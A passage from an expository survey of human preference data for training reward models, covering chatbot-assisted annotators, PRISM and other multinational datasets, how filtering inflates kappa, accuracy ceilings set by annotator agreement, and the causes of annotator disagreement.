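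The usual controls work badly against annotators who use chatbots. A chatbot passes attention tests and writes fluent explanations. Annotators who consult the same chatbot will also agree with one another, so their labels will look reliable. The dataset then contains a chatbot's preferences labelled as human ones. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, for example, tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it.

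Recent papers such as *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) and *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) study the problem directly. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) examined a related case, in which annotators corrected labels that an AI had already filled in for tables of emissions data. People with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected. The accuracy of the AI's labels on the first three screens made no difference to how people treated the next seven, so annotators didn't become more careful after seeing the AI make mistakes.

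Unlike that task, preference judgements often have no right answer, so annotators making them have even less reason to overrule the AI, though the experiment didn't test this. More than half of the annotators in the experiment skipped the survey about their attitudes to AI, which weakens the comparison between people who liked AI and people who didn't.

Speeding is an older problem, and Zhang and colleagues call it common in crowdsourced work. Timing helps detect it. A typical HelpSteer3-Preference task, including the conversation and both responses, contains about 6,000 characters. That is roughly 1,000 English words, or about four minutes of reading. Someone who finishes in 30 seconds can't have read it all, although their judgement may still be right if one response is obviously broken. PRM800K records the time spent on each solution, so other researchers can check it for speeding.

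### Pay and working conditions

Reported pay varies widely. Community Alignment's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Participants in PRISM earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, so paying all 1,500 cost about £16,000 before the recruitment platform's fees.

Wang and colleagues describe the annotation vendors' policies for HelpSteer3-Preference but give no hourly rates. Scale AI sets pay by skill, project and local cost of living. The vendor Translated says its active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage and can appeal against bad reviews. It also limits new sign-ups so that annotators spend less unpaid time looking for work.

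Workers and journalists describe much worse conditions elsewhere in the industry. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on US data workers' accounts of low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear evaluation standards. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports on underpaid Kenyan workers who train and moderate AI systems, and on the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for them. SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) calls the work essential but largely precarious. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (October 2026) reports accusations that Scale AI spied on people who train AI.

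This reporting covers data work in general and doesn't show how the annotators of any particular preference dataset fared. But the conditions it describes could plausibly lower label quality. Time pressure encourages skimming. If annotators might lose access to work after a bad review and don't know how reviewers judge, they have good reason to guess the expected answer instead of giving an honest one. Closer monitoring might catch more pasted judgements, but it also intrudes on workers' privacy.

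### PRISM: who prefers what

Even careful annotators can give misleading ratings if they differ from the people who will use the model. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first preference dataset to link ratings of chatbot answers to a detailed survey of each rater. The 1,500 raters were English speakers born in 75 countries, recruited through the crowdwork platform Prolific.

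Participants first answered questions about their background, their values and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. They then had up to six conversations, normally two on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. The team told every model to keep its answers to 50 words or fewer, to reduce the effect of length on the ratings.

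Participants in the survey largely agreed on the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness, which had average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little spread. They disagreed much more about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, which averaged 54.

Background somewhat influenced what people talked about. Older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people in any other region. But people from different backgrounds also raised the same questions. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

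The ranking of the 21 models depended on which group of participants rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, and Llama 7B fell seven among those in Asia. Some of this variation is probably chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people gave quite different rankings. The slider also adds noise, since the same person may use it inconsistently.

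The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the UK and US samples, had each group pick its highest-rated model, and measured how well that model suited everyone else.

Smaller groups more often picked models that people liked less. Groups drawn only from American men picked worse models for the US sample than groups drawn from everyone. Groups of 100 white Americans, however, tended to pick models that suited the whole US sample slightly better than those picked by a representative 100, but left non-white participants worse off. No model pleased everyone, and even the most popular one in the US sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside other models.

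PRISM's participants are still far from representative of the world's population. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) note in *PLURAL* that over 65% of PRISM's participants are white and over 40% come from the US or the UK. Kirk and colleagues chose some of this skew, because Prolific could match a sample to census data on age, sex and ethnicity only in those two countries.

### Newer datasets from several countries

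Later projects recruited more people, or replaced direct judgements with existing surveys.

| Project | People | Countries | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 countries of birth | Rated live answers from 21 models |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Chose the best of four answers |
| Zhang and colleagues' separate survey | 15,000 | The same five | Chose the best of four answers to fixed prompts |
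| PLURAL | 2,000 | 20 | Answered survey questions, from which AI models wrote preference pairs |

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same prompt. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which makes it easier to study individual preferences.

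Zhang and colleagues tried to recruit annotators who matched each country's population of AI users, but largely failed. In India, 69% of annotators were men. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. Annotators were also more educated than the target population, and the team couldn't correct this. The team assembled a subset of 2,215 people who roughly match their countries on age, gender and ethnicity, but warns against treating the subset as fully representative.

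The 15,000-person survey was closer to a true national sample. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each country, and each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast. They chose among responses that leaned towards different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Choices varied a great deal within each country, but the overall pattern was similar across all five. For everyday requests, then, recruiting in another country may add less variety than recruiting a wider range of people in the same one.

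This may not hold for moral or political questions. Agarwal and colleagues used the Integrated Values Survey, which covers topics such as the importance of family and work. From a person's answers alone, a simple program could identify which of five countries the person came from 89% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Zhang and colleagues suspect that they found no such difference between countries because their prompts were ordinary and non-political.

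PLURAL turns the survey answers into about 500,000 preference pairs. A language model takes a survey participant's answers, invents a scenario and writes one response that the person should like and one they should not. This is a cheap way to cover countries that crowdwork platforms barely reach. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't find enough people on Prolific in Malaysia or Zimbabwe even to test their results. But no survey participant saw the responses, so each label is an AI's guess about a real person. In a blind test with 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan, participants judged answers from models trained on PLURAL to be more typical of their country's values, which suggests that the guesses contain real information.

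Recruiting varied annotators also helps little if the answers they choose between are too similar. Zhang and colleagues asked 21 language models the survey's prompts in English. Nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a position that matched only 41% of people's preferences. When one model wrote four answers independently, at least one of them reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values in a single request raised this to 60%. Community Alignment uses this method so that annotators who prefer a traditional answer are more likely to have one to choose.

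### How a 70/30 split becomes a unanimous label

Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One response offers comfort through faith and the other is secular. 70% of the target population prefers the secular response and 30% prefers the religious one. A developer collects 1,000 similar prompts, has several randomly chosen people judge each pair, and keeps only the majority's choice.

| Annotators per pair | Pairs labelled "secular is better" | Score gap that fits these labels |
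|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 78% | 1.29 |
| 5 | 84% | 1.64 |
| 25 | 98% | 4.03 |
| Everyone | 100% | No limit |

The last column applies the Bradley-Terry formula, so a gap of 0.85 means that the reward model predicts a 70% preference. With one annotator per pair, the labels still reflect the 70/30 split. Adding annotators makes each label a more accurate record of the majority's view, but the dataset becomes less accurate about how divided people are. If everyone voted on every pair, all 1,000 labels would favour the secular response, and the data would no longer show that 30% of people preferred the other one.

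Keeping every vote solves this part of the problem, because the reward model then learns the gap of 0.85 however many people judge each pair. For this reason, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, ask developers to release individual labels. NVIDIA later released them for HelpSteer2.

This doesn't yet help the minority. The secular response still gets the higher score, so best-of-N would select it every time, and reinforcement learning would push the policy towards it. To serve both groups, the reward model also needs information that distinguishes them, such as a mention of prayer earlier in the conversation or a user setting. A dataset can provide that information only if it records the context or the annotator's background along with the vote.

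### A narrow trained pool or a representative one

A small, trained pool suits questions with a right answer or an agreed standard. Public opinion doesn't determine whether a proof is valid or a program runs, and most people in a representative sample of the population couldn't tell. Training also makes sense when a company has decided how its product should behave, such as keeping answers short, and needs annotators to apply that rule consistently. Because each annotator in a small pool does more of the work, the developer can check each one more thoroughly.

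When annotators come from a narrow pool, their shared views may also decide questions that their training didn't cover. HelpSteer2's annotators all lived in the US. HelpSteer3-Preference has annotators from 77 countries and regions, but about 85% of those who labelled the general part lived in the US, the UK or Canada. The wider spread comes from the multilingual part and the coding part, where 20% lived in India and 15% in Egypt. Labels for a general prompt about how to decline a family invitation politely therefore mostly reflect manners in the US, the UK and Canada.

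Xu and colleagues argue for a representative pool of annotators by comparing a preference dataset to an opinion survey. They recommend that developers define the target population, set quotas for each group and record annotators' backgrounds. Outsiders can rarely check whether companies do this, because after 2022 the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their annotators were.

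If some groups remain too small, the developer can give their votes more weight. Suppose people over 55 make up 30% of users but only 10 of 100 annotators. Each of their votes would count three times, and each of the others about 0.78 times. The result has the right balance, but it is only about as precise as one from 69 people chosen in the right proportions, because ten people carry 30% of the weight. Weighting also assumes that those ten resemble other people over 55, which is doubtful if they are the ones who managed the software without help.

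Annotators who choose by personal opinion might reward flattery. Community Alignment, whose annotators were told to use only their own opinion, is some evidence against this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined 9,432 of its English comparisons and found the chosen answer more agreeable than the rejected one in 16.5% of cases and less agreeable in 15.7%. But popular answers can still be wrong, and a representative pool of annotators has no special ability to notice the errors.

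A representative pool therefore suits choices about tone, values and contested topics, where PRISM's participants differed most. Some prompts need experts as well. If someone asks how to tell a child about a grandparent's dementia, doctors can check the medical facts in each answer, and a broad sample of parents can choose between the accurate ones. Recording the two judgements separately lets the developer see whether an answer lost because it was wrong or because people disliked its wording.

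## Measuring how far annotators agree

Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.791 for HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, while Zhang and colleagues report 0.389 for preferences derived from the same project's ratings. Both figures are correct, because an agreement score depends on the formula, the options annotators could choose from and, above all, which labels remained when it was calculated.

### Three measures, one set of judgements

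Suppose that two annotators compare the same 100 pairs of responses and may call a tie (the counts are invented).

| | Annotator 2: A better | Annotator 2: tie | Annotator 2: B better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: A better | 20 | 8 | 2 | 30 |
| Annotator 1: tie | 8 | 24 | 8 | 40 |
| Annotator 1: B better | 2 | 8 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of pairs with matching labels, here 20 + 24 + 20 = 64%. Some of those matches would occur by luck. If both annotators kept their overall mix of labels but handed them out at random, they would still match on 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 34% of pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

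$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.64 - 0.34}{1 - 0.34} \approx 0.45$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Plain kappa treats every mismatch alike, although "A better" against "B better" is a sharper conflict than "A better" against a tie. The quadratic weighted form gives each label a number (here −1, 0 and 1) and penalises the squared distance between them:

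$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2 \, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2 \, e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the observed share of pairs with labels i and j, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. In the example, 32 pairs have a squared distance of 1 and four have a squared distance of 4, so the observed average squared distance is 0.48. The average expected by chance is 1.2, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.48/1.2 = 0.60.

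The tie rule makes an even bigger difference. If the developer leaves out every pair that either annotator called a tie, 44 pairs remain. The annotators agree on 40 of them, for 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.82. The kappa for the same two people can therefore be 0.45, 0.60 or 0.82.

Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha all correct for agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators at a time, while the other two can compare larger groups. Wang and colleagues chose Cohen's kappa for HelpSteer2 because its roughly 1,000 annotators seldom rated many of the same items. They weighted it because a disagreement between ratings of 0 and 4 matters more than one between 0 and 1.

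### Why the figures can't be ranked

The number of options affects how often annotators agree. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four outputs, compared with the 73% typical of choices between two responses. If the options are equally popular, chance gives 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is therefore almost identical, at 0.47 for four options and 0.46 for two.

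Zhao and colleagues found a larger gap in their study of Chinese paintings, where five annotators were unanimous on 42.4% of comparisons but only 5.7% of ratings. Unanimity was harder to reach on ratings because they had five levels, while comparisons had three possible outcomes. The gap was much smaller when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons of the same pairs. At least four of the five annotators agreed on 52.7% of the converted comparisons and 65.6% of the direct ones.

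Kappa also depends on how common each label is. To validate the *PairPref* (2026) benchmark, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, yet kappa was 0, because their acceptance rates alone would produce that much agreement by chance. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports a milder case among AI judges. They agreed on 84.3% of labels for whether an answer was faithful to its sources, but 86% of the labels fell into one class, which lowered kappa. This problem mostly doesn't affect binary preference pairs. If a developer shows the two responses in random order, each position wins about half the time, and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1.

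Kappa for ratings similarly depends on how much the items vary. After filtering, HelpSteer2's annotators had a kappa of 0.791 for helpfulness but only 0.428 for coherence. Nearly all the responses were coherent, so the coherence ratings had half the spread of the helpfulness ratings. The kappas and spreads imply that two annotators typically differed by no more on coherence than on helpfulness. Kappa was lower for coherence because the responses themselves differed less in coherence.

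The same arithmetic explains a gap in HelpSteer3-Preference. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.896 for the general part and 0.857 for the multilingual part, whose annotators gave milder judgements and so used a narrower range of answers. With that narrower range, kappa would have been about 0.85 even if the multilingual annotators had differed from one another by exactly as much as the general ones. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that the multilingual annotators were less consistent.

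When annotators can choose a tie, ties cause much of the measured disagreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), people compared 120 pairs of answers. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.47 with ties included, and in 63% of the mismatches one annotator chose a tie while the other picked a winner. When both annotators picked a winner, their kappa averaged 0.68. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early study of reward models for summaries, avoids this issue by excluding every comparison in which someone expressed indifference.

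Rules for handling ties also affect reward models' scores. On the test set built by Jin and colleagues, one reward model was right 73.7% of the time without ties and 65.4% with them.

### How filtering produces agreement

HelpSteer2's kappas rose at two stages. During collection, Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines for unclear cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when a prompt is vague, and the vendor discarded work by annotators with low agreement. Some responses had up to five ratings, and the team kept the three that agreed most. These changes raised the helpfulness kappa from 0.465 to 0.706. The researchers then removed the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points, which raised the kappa to 0.791.

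| Attribute | Kappa at first | Gain during collection | Gain from the final filter | Kappa at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | +0.241 | +0.085 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | +0.243 | +0.078 | 0.793 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | +0.194 | +0.012 | 0.548 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | +0.218 | +0.041 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | +0.123 | +0.011 | 0.427 |

The final filter selected among existing ratings on the basis of helpfulness, so it can't have made anyone a better judge. Kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, which closely tracks helpfulness, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. If the filter had mainly caught careless annotators, their ratings of complexity and verbosity should have been poor as well, and removing them should have raised agreement on those attributes more.

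The earlier rise is harder to interpret. Clearer guidelines can produce a real improvement in agreement, and selection on helpfulness alone would not easily explain the 0.19 rise in agreement on verbosity at this stage. But the team changed the guidelines, the annotators and the choice of ratings at the same time, and no published figure separates their effects. By the end, about half of all annotations had been removed.

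Selecting only labels that match can produce perfect agreement even when the labels are random. Suppose five coin tosses label each item, with heads recorded as "A better" and tails as "B better". At least three of the five tosses always match, so keeping three matching tosses and discarding the other two gives a dataset with 100% agreement but no information about the responses.

This rule could affect fewer samples in HelpSteer2, which averaged 3.41 annotators per sample because the vendor added two more only when the first three disagreed widely. If every sample had either three or five annotators, about 20% had five, and the rest had no ratings to discard. If coin tosses replaced the annotators, and 20% of items got two extra tosses because the first three disagreed, keeping the three that agreed most would raise agreement from 50% to about 63%, and kappa from 0 to 0.27. That is far below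 perfect agreement, but still sizeable for random data.

Removing items with wide disagreement has a stronger effect. For each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues chose the three closest preferences. They then dropped pairs where these three still spanned more than two points, and after that pairs with an overall preference of 0. The table compares their results with those from applying the same rules to three labels picked at random from the six preference options.

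| Stage | HelpSteer2-Preference: kappa | HelpSteer2-Preference: pairs kept | Random labels: kappa | Random labels: pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 0.489 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Wide disagreement removed | 0.843 | About 90% | 0.83 | 28% |
| Averages of 0 removed | 0.878 | About 70% | 0.86 | 25% |

After filtering, random labels have nearly the same kappa as the real ones when the calculation uses the labels' numerical values. If the six options are treated as evenly spaced, random labels reach 0.76 and then 0.77. The filter keeps only triples of labels that lie close together, so the remaining labels agree closely even if they were assigned at random. HelpSteer2-Preference clearly isn't noise, but the evidence is its initial kappa of 0.489 and the large share of pairs that survived filtering, rather than the final kappa of 0.878.

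Even the share of pairs that survive filtering can mislead. With five annotators per pair, at least three labels must favour the same response, and those three never differ by more than two points. The rule would therefore keep every pair even if the labels were random. To judge a kappa computed after filtering, a reader also needs to know how many individual labels the developer discarded.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report an overall kappa of 0.890 after similar filtering, which they credit to strict recruitment and quality control as well as to the filter. They don't report kappa for the unfiltered labels, so readers can't separate the filter's effect from the others. They also compare the 0.890 with HelpSteer2-Preference's 0.878, but only the 0.890 includes pairs whose preference scores average 0. With those pairs included, the kappa for HelpSteer2-Preference is 0.843.

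Zhang and colleagues went back to the individual HelpSteer2 labels, kept every annotation, and took the difference between each annotator's two ratings as that person's preference. This gave the kappa of 0.389. For MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair and allows ties, kappa was 0.268. Annotators favoured different responses, and at least one had more than a slight preference, in 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs and 39% of MultiPref's. These kappas measure how far people agree when they first do the task, but they still don't show which dataset had better annotators, because the options, the people and the responses all differed.

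A filter may also remove items for reasons that have little to do with opinion. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, studied three people who labelled the emotions in 1,677 passages of a Hemingway novel. One of them had supplied emotions for only 184 passages. On those passages alone, agreement, measured by how far the labels overlapped, rose from 0.379 to 0.490. The researchers decline to call the higher number a corrected value. It describes a different set of passages, which all three people had labelled.

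High agreement doesn't necessarily make better training data. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 summary comparisons. The model trained on the set with the lowest agreement did clearly worst, but the most accurate model was trained on a set with a range of agreement levels, not on the set with the highest agreement. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, and that reward models learn only superficial lessons from such pairs. In *Learning to summarize*, leaving out low-confidence labels also made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the workers who agreed least with others did not help. Discarding labels also wastes the money spent on them.

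### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Developers often test a reward model by checking how often it picks the response that an annotator chose. Since annotators don't always agree, even a perfect model would score below 100%. Developers can calculate how far below from the agreement rate, under some assumptions.

Assume that every pair has one better response and that each annotator independently picks it with probability p. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

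$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

In *Learning to summarize*, annotators agreed with one another 72–73% of the time, and Shen and colleagues cite 73% for general instruction tasks. With a = 0.73, p is about 0.84. A reward model that always picked the better response would therefore match a single annotator's label only about 84% of the time.

A majority vote is more reliable. Three annotators produce the right majority if all three are right or exactly two are:

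$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.59 + 0.34 = 0.93$$

| Agreement between two annotators | Single label is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 67% | 75% | 80% |
| 65% | 77% | 87% | 92% |
| 73% | 84% | 93% | 97% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% | 99% |

Each figure is also the highest score to expect from a perfect reward model tested against labels of that kind. A model that scores 80% on single labels with 73% agreement is therefore much closer to perfect than it looks.

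A perfect model would agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other, because it disagrees only when that annotator is wrong, while two annotators can disagree because either one is wrong. Researchers sometimes treat the agreement rate itself as the limit on a model's score. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. The experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the researchers call a "practical upper bound". The formula gives a higher ceiling of about 83% against single experts, and about 92% against the majority's choice, which is what Lv and colleagues tested against.

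*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a language model exceeding the supposed limit set by annotator agreement. People judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with one another 56% of the time, but the model matched their majority vote 72% of the time.

### Testing the assumptions

*Learning to summarize* partly tests the majority-vote formula. Single annotators agreed with the researchers 72% of the time. If the researchers were as accurate as single annotators, the formula predicts that the majority vote of three annotators would agree with the researchers 78% of the time. The observed figure was 77%.

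The prediction would have failed badly if difficulty were extremely uneven. Suppose that people are unanimous on 44% of pairs and choose at random on the other 56%. Two annotators would still agree 72% of the time, but a majority vote wouldn't help, because the majority of three random choices is also random. The gain from 72% to 77% is evidence against this extreme case, at least for the comparisons that had enough labels to test.

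*TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, applies a version of the formula to labels with three options. A pairwise agreement of 71.7% implies that a typical annotator is right 83.9% of the time. At that accuracy, all three annotators should agree on 59% of items, and they did. If they had guessed at random on some items and all agreed on the rest, the same pairwise rate would have implied 62%. This check would not work with two options, because the pairwise rate then determines how often all three agree, whatever the mix of easy and hard items.

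Comparisons vary in difficulty, though. *Learning to summarize* reports agreement of about 65% between researchers on the hardest comparisons, which involved two summaries from the same policy, and about 80% on the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% after the researchers discussed their choices, but the formula doesn't apply to these later judgements because they are no longer independent.

Gooding and Mansoor give two examples from the same data, each a pair of summaries that 22 people voted on. The vote was 11–11 on one pair and 22–0 on the other. If everyone had an 84% chance of being right on each pair, an 11–11 split would occur about once in 5,000 pairs. The researchers picked these examples to make a point, so the examples don't show how common such pairs are.

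The ceiling is lower when some pairs are harder to label than others. If the same 73% agreement came from unanimous votes on 46% of pairs and coin tosses on the other 54%, the best possible model would match every label on the unanimous pairs and half the labels on the rest, for a total of 73%. For any agreement rate, the ceiling is lowest with this kind of mixture and highest when all pairs are equally difficult. At 73% agreement, the best possible model's score against single labels is therefore between 73% and 84%. For Lv and colleagues' majority labels, the range is 71% to 92%, so their bound would be correct only in the most extreme case.

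The assumption that there is one right answer is harder to defend. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that all methods that treat disagreement as noise assume the labels reveal a single hidden value. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) instead treats each label as a random draw from the preferences of a whole population, so p is the share of people who prefer the more popular response. A model that gives everyone the same answer still has the same ceiling, but the other 16% of labels are not errors.

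A model given information about who is choosing could also exceed this ceiling. In the earlier example of a 70/30 split between secular and religious comfort, two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time, and a model that always picks the secular response is right 70% of the time. A model given each person's group would be right every time. The ceiling therefore depends on why annotators disagree, which an agreement rate doesn't measure.

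Annotators' errors can also be correlated. If most annotators prefer the same fluent but false answer, they will agree with one another, and the formula will wrongly treat them as accurate. A reward model that correctly rates that answer lower will then score worse than one that rates it higher.

These limits make low scores on unfiltered labels less alarming. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models against every annotator's label, and most, including two leading models of 2024, were right 64–68% of the time. No model that scores responses without information about the reader could predict all of the remaining third correctly. Removing the disputed pairs from a test set would allow the same model to score higher.

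### Reliable averages, unreliable labels

Even when single labels are poor, their average can be good. If ρ is the reliability of one rating, meaning the share of its variation that reflects real differences between items, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Even a perfect predictor's correlation with the ratings can't exceed the square root of their reliability. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.138, so the best possible correlation with single ratings is 0.37. Averaging more ratings per image raises this ceiling without any change to the predictor. The ceiling was 0.737 for the study's average ratings, which corresponds to about seven ratings per image, and it would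 be 0.94 with 50.

Preference labels can give reliable averages even when individual labels are hard to predict. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), twelve annotators compared chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. The researchers repeatedly split the conversations in half and used each half to estimate how much people liked each of four positions. For overall preference, the reliability of these estimates was 0.966 without a "sponsored" label and 0.975 with one. Yet the best model, trained on the annotators' choices, predicted individual labels across all six questions only 56% and 51% of the time respectively, with three options to choose from. Ai and colleagues note that the high reliability does not define a ceiling on human performance. It shows that hundreds of conversations are enough to rank four positions, but not that any one label is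 dependable. A reward model trained on single labels learns from these less dependable judgments, although it can average out some of the noise across similar pairs.

*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates two ceilings for comparing models with people: how well a typical rater matches the average of the other raters, and how well an ideal model would match the average. A model that falls between the two predicts the group's average better than a typical person does, but that doesn't make it a better judge, because part of its advantage comes from having no individual quirks.

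Using the same labels to calculate the ceiling and to score the model can also give a misleading result, because the ceiling then fits the noise in those labels. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, one for estimating the ceiling and one for scoring. If a model still beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, the paper does not treat this as superhuman performance but as a sign that the ceiling is too low, that test labels have leaked into training, or that the two calculations followed different rules.

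## Telling mistakes, unstable opinions and real differences apart

An agreement rate shows how often annotators differ, but not why. Suppose a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and two annotators choose differently. The dataset records the same split vote whatever the reason. One annotator may have clicked the wrong button, or may have no firm view and would choose the other response next week. Or one may like detail and the other brevity, and both would make the same choice every time.

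Mistakes, unstable opinions and real differences need different treatment. A developer should correct or discard a mistake, because the annotator would not stand by it. An unstable opinion reflects a weak preference at best, and the developer can find out how weak only by asking the annotator again. A real difference between two people would remain however often they checked their answers, so "correcting" it means overruling one of them.

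### Why annotators disagree

The necklace question comes from MultiPref, one of two datasets that Zhang and colleagues used to study disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. Such pairs make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, the other dataset. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

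Mistakes alone could produce disagreement rates like these. If four annotators each pick the better response 84% of the time, and their errors are independent, all four will agree on only about half of the pairs.

To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then tested the categories by labelling 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

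| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length (verbosity) | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
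| Claims about what the model can do | 4% | 4% |

In one unclear prompt, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One response described such a server and the other acted as one. Both readings are valid, and even a better annotator couldn't have known which the user meant.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' errors, but their table supports only a weaker claim. The "errors" row covers faults in the responses, which one annotator may notice and another may miss or forgive. The text doesn't show whether an annotator skimmed or misclicked, so someone reading the pair later will find another explanation, such as length, which differs in most pairs. The researchers applied their categories only to pairs that annotators disagreed on, so they don't know how often unanimous pairs differ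 just as much.

The samples are also small. Even with 100 pairs, a share of 24% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The causes of disagreement depend on a dataset's prompts. MultiPref includes prompts that Anthropic collected to test harmlessness, which helps explain why so many of its disagreements concern refusals.

### Clear winners on divided pairs

Standard reward models tend to hide split votes, whatever their cause. Zhang and colleagues trained several models from Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They trained one to predict HelpSteer2's averaged ratings. When annotators agreed on the winner, its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average. The gap was 0.86 when most annotators rated the responses equally. When some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, the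 gap was 1.34, closer to that for a clear win than to that for a tie.

Training on every vote instead of only the majority's choice did not solve the problem. On MultiPref, this lowered a Bradley-Terry model's average confidence in its preferred response from 0.79 to 0.67 where people agreed on a winner, and from 0.66 to 0.58 where they mostly called a tie. A single score gap can't show whether a near tie means that nobody has a strong preference or that two groups have strong opposing preferences.

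AI judges have the same weakness. On MultiPref, a language model picked a winner for 73.8% of the pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of the pairs where they agreed on a winner.

More votes per item give a clearer picture of how annotators' opinions split. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgements per item on open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They found that reward models' scores tracked people's average ratings less closely when annotators disagreed or when the responses were of similar quality. Some of this drop would occur with any model, because responses of similar quality have a narrow range of average ratings, which lowers correlations, and an average of conflicting ratings is less precise.

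### Predicting the spread of opinion

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference between two responses' scores then follows a bell curve too:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

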